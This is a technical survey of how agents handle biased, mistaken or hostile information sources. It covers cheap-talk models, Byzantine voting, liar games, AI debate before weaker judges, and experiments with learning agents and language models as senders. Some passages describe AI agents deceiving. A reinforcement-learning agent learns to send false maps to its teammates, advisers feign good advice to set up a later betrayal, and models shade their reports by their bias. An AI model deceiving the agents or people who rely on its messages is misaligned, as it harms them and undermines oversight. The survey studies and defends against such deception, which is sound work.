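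The difficulty is deciding how to act when the reports disagree. Suppose one source has a bias of +0.12 and reports 0.70, while a second has a bias of −0.12 and reports 0.50. If the truth is 0.50, the first source has lied, and it gains from any action between 0.50 and 0.74. If the truth is 0.70, the second has lied, and it gains from any action between 0.46 and 0.70. To deter both lies, the agent has to choose an action outside both ranges, such as 0.40.

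That makes sense only if the agent believes the state is 0.40, which neither source reported. Bayes' rule permits this belief because the reports never differ in equilibrium. But real sources make mistakes. If each has a small chance of misreading the state, a disagreement probably means that one of them did, and the agent should choose about 0.60. The upward-biased source then gains by reporting 0.70 when the truth is 0.50. Battaglini proved that truthful reporting on a single scale cannot be sustained when sources make such mistakes, however rarely, so acting on the lower report doesn't work either.

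An agent that hears from two opposed sources can still choose wrongly when lying is penalized, even though a penalty makes a single source's reports much easier to interpret. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models an agent choosing between two alternatives, with sources whose payoffs fall as their lies get bigger. In some equilibria the agent always chooses correctly, but these require it to explain an unexpected report by assuming that a source has deliberately harmed itself. In equilibria with more natural beliefs, each source mixes truth with exaggeration, and the agent sometimes chooses wrongly. If the sources are mirror images of each other, the agent follows the more extreme report, so it picks option A when one source claims that A is better by 3 and the other claims that B is better by 2.

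It matters that the agent has only two options. Vaccari notes that in an earlier model by Emons and Fluet, where the agent can choose any number, opposed sources exaggerate in opposite directions and the agent can reliably work out the truth.

### Asking each source what it has no reason to lie about

Asking several sources works better when the agent needs to know two numbers. Suppose it must set a hardware budget and a staff budget, and the right amounts are 60 and 40 (in thousands of dollars). A department head wants 10 more than the right amount for each. A hardware vendor wants 10 more for hardware and 10 less for staff. Each source's loss is the squared gap between the budget set and the budget it wants, added over the two budgets.

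The head is biased only about the total, so the agent asks the head how much more should go to hardware than to staff. The vendor is biased only about the split, so the agent asks the vendor for the total. The honest answers are 20 and 100, which give 60 for hardware and 40 for staff.

Neither gains by lying. The head would like budgets of 70 and 50, so it loses 10² + 10² = 200 if it tells the truth. If it claimed a difference of 30, the agent would choose 65 and 35, and the head would lose 5² + 15² = 250. The vendor would like 70 and 30. If it claimed a total of 110, the agent would choose 65 and 45, and the vendor's loss would also rise from 200 to 250. The size of the bias does not matter; for example, a head that wanted 1,000 more for each budget would still lose an extra 50 by telling the same lie.

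The right question for one source depends on the other's bias. If the vendor wanted more hardware but had no view on staff, the agent would ask the vendor for the total and the head for the hardware budget. A lie by the head would then shift money between the budgets, and a lie by the vendor would change only the staff budget. Neither source wants the change its own lie would cause. The method fails only if the two biases lie along the same line, for example if both sources want the two budgets to rise by equal amounts. Both would then be honest about the split but not about the total.

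In Battaglini's 2002 version, full revelation is possible in almost every case with more than one dimension, however large the conflict of interest. Every pair of answers describes some possible state, so the agent never has to interpret a contradiction and doesn't need the strange beliefs that a single dimension required.

It is even somewhat resistant to collusion. If the head and the vendor agreed to claim a difference of 30 and a total of 110, the agent would choose 70 and 40, and each source's loss would fall from 200 to 100. But if the vendor kept to this deal, the head could cut its loss to 50 by reporting the true difference of 20, so the deal would collapse unless something enforced it, such as a common owner.

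Limits on the possible states can again prevent full revelation. In *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) consider a fixed public budget for education, the military and healthcare. One analyst wants more for education and another wants more for the military, so the policymaker asks each about the item that the other favours. If the answers are 60% for education and 70% for the military, they add up to more than the whole budget, so at least one analyst has lied. The policymaker can't tell which, and must choose a response that rewards neither. Such a response always exists if the biases are small relative to the range of possible states. If the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, full revelation is impossible.

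People in the laboratory follow the construction when it is simple. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, used four states arranged in a square, each either left or right and either up or down. When each sender could report only on its own dimension, receivers almost always followed both reports. When the researchers removed one of the four states, so that two reports could point to a state that didn't exist, the players followed the equilibrium less often. Receivers who got such an impossible pair also didn't respond in the way that, in the theory, deters lying.

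### An expert and a quack

So far both sources have known the answer. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a judge who hears from one expert who knows the answer and one quack who knows nothing. The judge doesn't know which is which and has to pick one. Each source wants only to be picked.

The state is equally likely to be any number from −1 to 1. The judge has her own estimate of it, which is off by at most ε, with every error in that range equally likely. She can therefore rule out any answer more than ε from her estimate. If only one answer is left, it came from the expert. If both are left, she has to choose between them.

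Suppose ε is 0.5. An answer of 0 from the quack passes half the time, while an answer of 1 passes a quarter of the time. If the judge tossed a coin whenever both answers passed, the quack would stick to safe answers near the middle. In the best equilibrium, she favours the more extreme answer. A quack whose answer passes gets picked 42% of the time if it said 0 and 83% of the time if it said 1. Its overall chance of being picked is about 21% either way, so it is willing to spread its answers evenly over the range.

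The judge loses nothing by favouring extreme answers. Because the quack's answers now have the same distribution as the truth, two answers that both pass are equally likely to be the expert's. The expert does best by telling the truth, since a false answer could only reduce its chances of being picked.

The quack's answer passes the test with probability ε − ε²/3, and the judge then picks the wrong source half the time. Her chance of picking the expert is therefore

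1 − ε/2 + ε²/6

This comes to 95% when ε is 0.1, 79% when it is 0.5 and 67% when it is 1. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other equilibrium, debate format or rule announced in advance can do better. Once the expert is truthful, the judge and the quack are playing a zero-sum game, so the judge gains nothing by committing to a rule. The bound assumes that she must pick one of the two sources. If she could commit to a rule and also reject both, she could make them reveal which one is the expert, because both know.

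The model applies mainly to people who compare two chatbot answers, one from a system with access to the relevant documents and one from a system that is making things up. In the model, a system's reputation affects how it bluffs. If the judge starts out two-thirds sure that one source is the expert and ε is 0.5, that source, when it is the quack, gives only answers between −0.5 and 0.5, while its less trusted rival would bluff over the whole range. The model doesn't cover a hostile source, which would accept not being picked if it could mislead the judge.

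### How many hostile sources a vote can survive

An agent with several sources can take a majority vote. If up to f sources may be hostile and the honest ones all know the answer, the majority is correct when there are at least 2f + 1 sources, because the honest ones then outnumber the hostile ones. With only 2f sources, the hostile ones can force a tie.

For numerical reports, the median also protects against a hostile minority. Suppose three honest sources estimate a cost at 48, 50 and 53, and two hostile ones report 1,000. The median is 53, while the average is about 430. With at least 2f + 1 reports, f hostile sources cannot push the median outside the range of the honest reports.

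The guarantee is weaker when honest sources make mistakes. Suppose two of seven sources are hostile and always vote for the wrong answer, while the other five are honest and each is independently right 80% of the time. The majority is then right only if at least four of the five honest sources are, which happens 74% of the time. Asking one of the seven at random gives the right answer only 57% of the time, but a single source known to be honest would be right more often than the majority.

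Agents that must all act the same way face a further problem, because a hostile source can tell different agents different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a siege in which some of the generals are traitors.

Suppose a coordinator sends an instruction to agents A and B. A receives "buy", and B tells A that it received "sell". Either the coordinator sent them different instructions or B is lying, and A can't tell which. A has to obey an honest coordinator, and this one might be honest, so A buys. If the coordinator did send B "sell", B sells by the same reasoning, so a dishonest coordinator can make two honest agents act differently.

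If there are three recipients instead of two, they can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. If a dishonest coordinator sends "buy", "buy" and "sell", all three end up with the same list and buy. If the coordinator is honest and one recipient lies, each honest recipient has two true reports and one false one. Lamport and colleagues proved that tolerating f dishonest participants requires at least 3f + 1 participants in total, so one dishonest participant requires at least four and two require at least seven.

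Unforgeable signatures remove this requirement. If B can show A a signed instruction to sell, A knows that the coordinator is dishonest, and the honest agents can coordinate however many traitors there are. But a signature proves only who sent a message, so an agent that wants to know whether the message is true still needs a majority of honest sources.

### Votes that aren't separate

All of these thresholds depend on how many sources could turn hostile. If five sources are copies of one model, whatever corrupts one may corrupt all five, raising f from 0 to 5.

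The same problem arises with honest mistakes. Suppose each of five sources is wrong 20% of the time on yes-or-no questions.

| The five sources | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Five independent models | 6% |
| Five models with a shared flaw that makes all of them wrong 10% of the time | 11% |
| Three copies of one model and two independent models | 20% |
| Five copies of one model | 20% |

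In the second row, adding more models with the same flaw can never bring the error rate below 10%. In the third row, the two independent models have no effect on the result because the three copies always outvote them. Colluding sources are worse than copies because they can vote honestly on most questions and coordinate their lies on the ones that matter.

An agent should therefore count operators, underlying models and sources of evidence instead of names. If three of the five sources share a model, it could give those three a single vote. With three votes that are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, half the error rate of counting all five separately.

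Direct observation can help in cases where adding more votes doesn't. *Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking in the Partial Information Setting* (Gadjov and Pavel, 2021) points out that if an agent's costs don't match what others told it, the agent knows that somebody gave it false information, but not who. The paper's algorithm lets each agent observe some of the others' actions directly and uses these observations to filter the messages.

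### Many questions to one liar

An agent with only one source can still check that source's answers against each other. In the Rényi–Ulam game, one player picks one of N objects and the other tries to identify it with q yes-or-no questions. The first player may lie up to k times.

Spencer (2003), in *LIAR!*, sets the puzzle of 100 objects, ten questions and one lie. For each object, there are 11 possible records of the answers, one with no lie and ten with a lie on one of the questions. The questioner needs every record to point to a single object, which takes 1,100 different records. Ten yes-or-no answers allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the liar wins. In general, the questioner can't be sure of winning unless

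N × (number of ways to place at most k lies among q answers) ≤ 2^q

The questioner can win with eleven questions. To identify one object among a million, 20 questions are enough if no answer is a lie, and 25 are enough if at most one is. Asking every question twice, and a third time if the two answers disagree, could take 41.

The questioner can also find the answer when the number of lies grows with the number of questions, as long as the share of lies among the answers stays small enough. *Three Thresholds for a Liar* (Spencer and Winkler, 1992) shows that the tolerable share depends on the rules of the game.

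| Rule | Share of lies that the questioner can tolerate |
|---|---|
| At every point in the game, lies make up no more than this share of the answers so far | Below 1/2 |
| Lies make up no more than this share of all the answers by the end | Below 1/3 |
| The same, but the answerer sees all the questions before answering any | Below 1/4 |

Below the threshold, the number of questions needed grows only logarithmically with N, but above it, no number of questions guarantees that the questioner will win.

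To see where the one third comes from, suppose there are three objects, 30 questions and up to ten lies. The answerer doesn't need to choose an object in advance, as long as its answers fit at least one. It can answer any question in a way that counts against at most one of the three. If the questioner keeps asking about object A, the answers rule A out after 11 questions, because A would require 11 lies. That leaves 19 questions to separate B from C. The answerer alternates between answers that count against B and answers that count against C, so both are still possible at the end, one requiring ten lies and the other nine.

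The one-quarter threshold applies to questionnaires fixed in advance. An agent can tell two objects apart only if their true answers differ on more than twice as many questions as there can be lies. With many objects, some pair will differ on only about half of the questions, so fewer than a quarter of the answers can be lies. An agent that suspects its source should therefore ask one question at a time and use each answer to choose the next question. It also needs some reason to believe that the number of lies is limited, because a source that can lie as often as it likes can make its answers useless.

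### Debate before a weaker judge

In the form of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, like the earlier one in which talk was worthless, but here the two sources are the opponents, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

A judge in a debate could do better than the judge in Hörner and Onuchic's model, who can compare the answers only with her own rough estimate, because an opponent can point out a specific error to check. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check only one. She finds the error 1% of the time if she picks a step at random, but every time if an opponent knows where it is and points to it.

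The method fails if the opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step in the argument either. A dishonest debater can construct such arguments deliberately. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025 called prover–estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover then picks an estimate it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

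In the 100-step example, the estimator could give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being sound. To restore confidence in the argument, a prover has to show where an estimate is too low, so hiding the error no longer helps. The guarantee requires arguments to be stable, meaning that very small changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion.

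Experiments from 2026 had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate is a better way for weaker judges to grade stronger models than showing the judge only the answer or having a single adviser argue for it. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate gave the weaker overseer the best chance of success for a given gap in ability, though that chance fell as the stronger system improved.

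*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) recorded what judges believed before the debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Human judges improved. Among AI judges in one setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% correct (p = 0.044), while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). The fall could be chance, but Sonnet 4 clearly didn't get the benefit the theory predicts. Debate helps little when the judge can't tell sound objections from merely persuasive ones.

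In an informal chess trial in 2023, a weak player faced a computer with the help of three stronger advisers, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose. Taking a vote was useless because the liars were the majority. The player won anyway, but finished 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

That liar had mostly given good advice to build trust for a later betrayal, but the computer's position collapsed before the betrayal came. The liar once invented a danger to steer the player away from what looked like the best move, and the danger turned out to be real. The player also rejected a good sacrifice suggested by the honest adviser because it looked suspicious. The player judged the moves instead of the advisers, and found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of them. The organizer managed only two games, so this is an anecdote, and the advisers weren't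 much stronger than the player.

### Choosing a single source

Sometimes the agent can ask only one source one question. If two sources are biased in the same direction about a single number, it should ask the less biased one, which can report the number more precisely.

If two sources have equal and opposite biases, the better one to ask depends on which states matter most. In the contractor example, a source with a bias of +0.12 can credibly say whether the right budget is below 0.26, while one with a bias of −0.12 can credibly say whether it is above 0.74. An agent that mainly wants to spot unusually expensive jobs should therefore ask the second source, which wants budgets kept low.

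An agent making a yes-or-no decision can benefit from asking a source that leans the same way it does. Suppose an eager adviser approves every good product and half of the bad ones, while a cautious adviser rejects every bad product and half of the good ones. As before, the buyer gains $4 from a good product and loses $4 on a bad one.

| Share of good products | Average gain without advice | With the eager adviser | With the cautious adviser |
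|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| 60% | $0.80 | $1.60 | $1.20 |

Each adviser misjudges half of one kind of product, so the agent should choose the one whose mistakes fall on the rarer kind. When most products are bad, the agent already leans against buying, so approval from a cautious adviser is the most useful news. The best choice can also depend on the stakes. If a bad product cost $40, the cautious adviser would be the better choice in both rows.

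When an agent needs two numbers, it should look for a source that is neutral about whatever the agent doesn't know. For example, an agent that already has a fixed total to spend should ask a department head how to split it, because the head wants more of everything but is neutral about the split.

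## What learning algorithms settle on when they communicate

The definition of an equilibrium doesn't cover how two agents reach one. With a bias of 0.08, the budgeting game had three equilibria, including babbling, and an algorithm that starts by sending messages at random might end up at any of them, or at none. Researchers have studied this by having learning algorithms play the game millions of times.

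### A source that learns from a table

The simplest learner keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each message. Each entry estimates the payoff from sending that message in that state. In every round the source observes the state, picks a message from that row, sees how the querying agent reacts and updates the one entry it used:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payoff − old estimate)

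With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of −0.05 and a payoff of −0.01, the new estimate is −0.046. This method is a form of *Q-learning*. The source doesn't need to know or reason about what the querying agent wants.

The source has to explore, because it can learn what a message is worth only by sending it. The usual rule gives messages with higher estimated worth a higher probability, and a number called the temperature controls how strongly the rule favors them. If two messages have estimates of −0.01 and −0.05, the source picks the better one 51% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.01. The temperature starts high and falls during training.

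### When both sides learn

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, let two such learners play the budgeting game with 21 evenly spaced states from 0 to 1. The querying agent had its own table, with a row for each of the 21 messages and a column for each of 41 actions. They ran 1,000 simulations for each bias from 0 to 0.5, in steps of 0.01. Each simulation lasted up to ten million rounds, and exploration faded towards zero as it ran.

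The learners didn't settle on babbling when a more informative equilibrium existed. The source revealed nearly everything when its bias was very low and almost nothing when its bias was very high, where babbling is the only equilibrium. At biases in between, both sides' average payoffs were close to those of the most informative equilibrium and often higher.

Economists use the term *overcommunication* for a source sending more information than any equilibrium allows, which means at least one side could still do better by changing its strategy. With a bias of about 0.2, the querying agent could have improved its payoff by about 10% by responding optimally to the strategy the source had learned. When exploration faded more slowly, the agents played closer to equilibrium and the source sent less excess information.

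Condorelli and Furlan also matched ten sources with ten querying agents at random. Each group arrived at a common code, though it took about ten times as many rounds. Communication stayed high under most changes to the payoffs and to the probabilities of the states. But in one variation, where low states were more likely than high ones, the querying agent did worse than if it had ignored the source. Condorelli and Furlan couldn't explain this. Listening can make an agent worse off while it is still learning how its source behaves, though not once it knows.

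### Escaping from babbling

In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (February 2026), Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen proved results about a similar game in which only the source learns from a table. The querying agent knows the source's current strategy, including how often it explores. It always replies with the average state given the message and doesn't try to train the source. Their motivating example is a rental platform whose algorithm suggests prices to many hosts.

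The first case is shared interests, where b = 0. Suppose the source is babbling, so every message leads to an action of 0.50. By chance, its estimate of the value of sending message 7 in state 0.80 rises a little, and it becomes twice as likely to send message 7 in that state as in any other. The querying agent now responds to message 7 with an action of 0.514. In state 0.80, the source does slightly better with this action than with 0.50, so its estimate rises further. In state 0.20 it does slightly worse, so it starts to avoid message 7 there. Message 7 comes to mean "high", and the source is no longer babbling.

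The same process rules out many other poor codes. Calvano and colleagues prove that, with shared interests, learning can settle only near equilibria that pass three tests:

- The states that share a message have no gaps between them.
- The source reveals the middle state exactly. An unused message turns up only through exploration, so the querying agent answers it with 0.50, and the source soon learns to send such a message when 0.50 is right.
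- Neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one.

An example shows why the third test holds. One group contains states 0.75 and 0.80, and the next runs from 0.85 to 1.00. Their averages are 0.775 and 0.925, so in state 0.85 the source is indifferent between the two messages and sends each half the time. This raises the averages to 0.79 and 0.936. The source now does better in state 0.85 by sending the lower group's message, so that state joins the lower group and both groups have three states.

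With 21 states, the least informative code that passes all three tests reveals each of the three middle states exactly and merges the rest into groups of two, three and four, moving outwards on each side. Even this code removes 98% of the querying agent's expected squared error, while full honesty would remove all of it. With more states, the minimum reduction gets closer to 100%.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations that started from babbling and found values between 98.0% and 99.5%. Another 1,000 started from full honesty and ended between 98.5% and 99.7%. None of the 2,000 runs ended in full honesty, although both sides would have gained from it.

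### Why exploration limits honesty

The honest runs broke down because the querying agent can't tell an experiment from a sincere message. Suppose the source tells the truth 80% of the time and sends a random message the other 20%. The querying agent should then respond to the message "0.90" with the action 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, and to "1.00" with 0.90. In state 0.90, the source gets the action it wants by claiming 1.00. The querying agent is right to discount the messages, but doing so gives the source a reason to exaggerate, even though both want the same action.

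Once the source exaggerates, several states near each end of the scale share a message. With 21 states, the source starts to benefit from exaggerating in state 0.95 when it explores more than about 5% of the time. Exploration eventually fell far below that in the simulations, but by then these groups of states had formed, and they remain an equilibrium when exploration is rare. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the temperature very slowly, the source nearly always stopped grouping states and became fully honest.

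### A code that never stops changing

When the source is biased, the learning never settles. Calvano and colleagues prove that with 21 states and any bias above 0.025, the source's strategy can't converge to any equilibrium. In an equilibrium with a biased source, the source doesn't distinguish between some states, so either some messages go unused or it uses several messages for the same group of states. Unused messages lead to an action of 0.50, which gives the source a reason to send them in states just below the middle. Using several messages for the same group is unstable because any small difference in how the source uses them gives them different meanings, and learning amplifies the difference.

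In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the source ended up merging the high states in a stable way while its code for the low states kept rotating. Calvano and colleagues call the pattern an "escalator". With a bias of 0.1, it works roughly like this:

1. Each low state starts with its own message. In state 0.10 the source wants an action of 0.20, so it learns to send the message for 0.20. The other low states also move up to a higher state's message.
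2. No state moves down to take over the lowest message, so the source now sends it only when exploring.
3. Exploration is equally likely in every state, so the querying agent learns nothing from this message and answers it with 0.50.
4. In state 0.40, the source wants exactly 0.50. It tries the abandoned message, likes the result and adopts it.
5. The message now identifies a state near 0.40, separating it from the lower states that had been copying its old message. Those states begin to copy the new one, another message at the bottom falls out of use, and the cycle repeats.

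At any moment, most low states have a message that few other states share. A querying agent that knows the current code can therefore identify these states almost exactly, and on average it does better than in the best equilibrium. The source does better too, because its expected loss is still the agent's error plus b².

This doesn't contradict Crawford and Sobel's limit on what a single message can convey, which applies to sources that have already found their best lie. A source that learns slowly keeps trying to exaggerate, but by the time it has learned a profitable exaggeration, the querying agent has already adjusted. A company that lets such an algorithm choose its messages therefore gets some of the benefit of commitment without signing a contract.

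The benefit depends on how quickly exploration fades. Slow fading led to full honesty when interests agreed, but it eventually lowered the source's payoff when the source was biased. A designer who isn't sure whether interests conflict can't choose one speed that is best in both cases.

The most demanding assumption is that the querying agent already knows the source's code. Calvano and colleagues show that their theorems still hold if the agent has to learn the code, as long as it learns much faster than the source. If it learns more slowly, they expect messages to convey less and think communication might collapse into babbling, but they haven't tested this. A shopping agent that meets a seller's algorithm once a month would learn slowly.

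### Why one pair settles and the other doesn't

| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Querying agent | Learns from its own payoffs | Knows the source's strategy and replies optimally |
| Exploration | Fades towards zero | Fades to a small permanent level |
| Shared interests | Nearly full honesty | At least 98% of the possible gain with 21 states |
| Biased source | Settles close to the best equilibrium or beyond it | Keeps cycling and conveys more than the best equilibrium |

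The treatment of abandoned messages probably explains most of the difference. When both sides learn and exploration dies out, the source stops sending an abandoned message. The querying agent's response to that message then stays where it last was, so the source has no reason to return to it. In the model with permanent exploration, the response to an abandoned message returns to 0.50, which starts the next cycle of escalation. Condorelli and Furlan also stopped each run once both strategies had barely changed for 10,000 rounds, when little exploration remained to disturb them.

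Although their headline results differ, both papers find that a biased source reveals more than equilibrium theory allows, and that this advantage shrinks when exploration fades more slowly. Neither gives much reason to expect babbling from simple learners whose interests conflict only mildly.

### Neural networks with conflicting interests

Tables become impractical when there are too many states to list, so most work on communication between learning agents uses neural networks, which can generalize from one state to similar ones. The early results were discouraging. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent was given only its own values for the items. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. In one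 version, the agents could not see each other's proposals and could exchange only strings of symbols with no meaning agreed in advance.

Selfish agents never learned to use the symbols. They obtained 75% of the highest possible joint payoff, compared with 77% when they couldn't communicate, and their messages mostly repeated a single symbol. They reached 87% when they could also see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. Agents rewarded for the pair's total payoff reached 99% with symbols alone.

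Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. They also cited Crawford and Sobel as showing that communication should disappear once interests diverge by a finite amount. That overstates the result, because some communication survives in the uniform-quadratic game up to a bias of 1/4. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports a similar failure from 2019, in games where each agent can gain at the group's expense.

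More encouragingly, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, found that standard learning algorithms did communicate when interests partly conflicted. They placed the states on a circle, so that the source's bias became an angle and no state was at the end of a scale. The algorithms communicated less as the angle grew, and hardly at all at 120 degrees or more. The researchers also distinguished communication, which benefits both sides, from manipulation, where the source gains at the querying agent's expense. They then re-examined the negotiation game and concluded that the selfish agents had not communicated because communication emerges only if both sides benefit from it. After a small change to the game, selfish agents communicated successfully.

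### An agent that learned to send false maps

In the negotiation game, both agents learned from scratch, so neither had a reason to trust the other's symbols. A source can do far more damage when the others already rely on its messages. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a cooperative team whose members shared their observations with their neighbours. They then replaced one member with an agent rewarded only for its own results, and trained it while keeping the others' strategies fixed.

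In one task, six agents explored a map and earned a reward for each cell that nobody had visited. In another, only the cells in one half of the map counted. In a third, 16 agents had to reach separate goals without occupying the same cell. The table gives the average reward per agent, first when the selfish agent couldn't send messages, then when it could, and finally after the others had trained further.

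| Task | Agent | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent sends messages | Others retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map | Selfish | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| | Others | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Half of the map | Selfish | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| | Others | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Separate goals | Selfish | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| | Others | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Being able to send messages raised the selfish agent's reward by 112% to 229%. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an agent's surroundings from its messages, to find out what the messages meant. The cooperative agents' messages matched what those agents saw, while the selfish agent's messages were false and misled the other agents about which cells were already covered.

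The selfish agent learned to lie because it got no reward for cells that another agent reached first. Nobody had rewarded it for lying or for harming the others. When Blumenkamp and Prorok physically separated the agents so that they no longer competed for cells, the selfish agent got the same reward whether or not it could send messages.

The training method gave the liar an unusual advantage because it calculated directly how changes to the selfish agent's messages would alter the other agents' actions, which an outsider would have to learn by trial and error. The last column shows recovery only against a liar the others had already met, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left to future work the case where both sides keep adapting. Still, the retrained team did about as well as it had when the selfish agent was silent, or slightly better, so a team that can keep learning can recover from the damage.

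### Attacks on the channel and defences with proofs

An attacker can also change messages in transit without tampering with the agents themselves. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, May 2026) tested this on trained teams. In the largest task, up to 20 agents followed routes through four intersections and could see only a short distance. The attacker knew the whole system and could alter some of the messages reaching one agent at a time.

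When the agents shared everything they observed, attacks raised the average number of collisions per run from 0.14 to as many as 22. When the agents used a learned code with only four possible messages, the worst attack raised the average from 0.16 to 0.67. The attacks changed the victim's action at least 96% of the time with full sharing and at most 21% of the time with the four-message code.

A small vocabulary isn't a general defence, however. In a navigation task, even without an attack, the team with a four-message vocabulary received less than half the reward of the team that shared its observations (0.68 against 1.56), and the worst attack reduced the four-message team's reward to about zero. Some attacks improved a team's results, which suggests that the agents weren't fully trained. Standen and colleagues tested only these two ways of communicating, so the comparison may not apply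 to others.

Attackers may also learn which changes do the most harm, and *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) describes earlier work in which they do. According to *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026), some defences try to detect and repair false messages, while others train agents against simulated attackers. A few defences come with proofs.

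*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) gives a provable method in which an agent works out what it would do based on each small subset of its messages, then combines the results. For example, ten messages form 45 pairs. If one message is false, 36 of the pairs exclude it and can outvote the rest. If three are false, only 21 pairs exclude all of them, which is less than a majority. Because each of these decisions uses only two messages, the method suits tasks where a little information is enough to choose well.

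*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, September 2026) presents a method for protecting the learning process itself. Agents learn as a team by exchanging information with neighbours. Earlier methods guaranteed only that agents under attack would end up near the result they would have reached without one. With the new method, agents provably reach that exact result by using redundancy in messages relayed over two links to identify the reliable ones.

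The proof requires the agents to estimate values and team rewards with linear formulas, and the network to have enough overlapping connections, a condition a computer can check efficiently. It also assumes that the attacker controls only the links between agents, so it doesn't cover a source that lies about what it has seen, like Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) does cover malicious agents, but only if they are a minority and the honest agents' answers cluster around the right one.

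## How language-model agents lie and believe in experiments

The learning algorithms started with meaningless messages and practised for millions of rounds. A language model starts with a language, habits from training and often written instructions about its goal, and it usually plays without practising first. Researchers have tested language models as sources, as querying agents and in both roles at once. Almost all of the tested models now have successors, so the results are better evidence of how these agents can fail than of how often the newest ones do.

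### Sources that announce the state plus their bias

In June 2026 Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the source in the budgeting game. Each model saw the state, its bias and the payoff rule, then sent one message. Four answered without step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B), and four were newer reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3). All eight now have successors. The experiment took 39,569 calls and covered five biases and five wordings of the instructions, with 200 states for each combination.

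Under ordinary instructions, the models announced the state plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. To measure how much the messages revealed, the researchers divided the scale into 20 equal parts and calculated the percentage by which a message reduced uncertainty about which part contained the state. The averages below exclude Llama 3.3 because 16% of its replies broke the required format.

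| Bias | Uncertainty removed in the best equilibrium | Uncertainty removed by the models' messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 18% | 82% |

The models conveyed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows. The results were almost the same whether the instructions stressed honesty or told the model to maximize its own payoff.

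A report of 0.62 when the state is 0.50 is false, but it does little harm. An agent that knows the bias can subtract it and recover the exact state. An agent that takes the report at face value is off by only 0.12. That is a squared error of 0.0144, less than the expected squared error of 0.035 in the best equilibrium.

The models had nothing to gain from being vaguer, because no live agent was reading their messages. A statistical decoder learned from each model's past messages which state each message indicated, so it removed any constant padding. With such a reader, the source loses b² if it fully reveals the state, and b² plus the reader's error if it plays the equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the experiment doesn't show what these models would do when vagueness benefits them.

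The reasoning models could produce the equilibrium when told that it consists of intervals and how many there are. With this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in 20–64%. The four models without reasoning almost never did. Following the hint usually left the source worse off, as the b² calculation predicts.

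To test whether the models were working out the intervals themselves, the researchers also gave them a false hint that overstated the number of intervals by two. No equilibrium has that many. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and named a true equilibrium interval in 9–35% of its messages. The other models did so in at most 2% of theirs, so GPT-5.5 may have been applying a textbook formula to whatever number it received.

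### A decoder that misread the messages

The first analysis of the hint experiment missed the reasoning models' ability altogether because its decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from that number to the state. This worked for plain reports such as "0.62", but after the hint, one model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another. The decoder treated these as 7 and 0.51 on the same scale.

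With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven equilibrium intervals to six decimal places in 80% of its messages. But the decoder classified it as using only two intervals and estimated that its messages removed 17% of the uncertainty. A corrected decoder, which treated ranges, labels and plain numbers separately, found six intervals and estimated 54%. The researchers also checked the result without fitting anything, by searching each message for an interval and comparing it with the correct ones.

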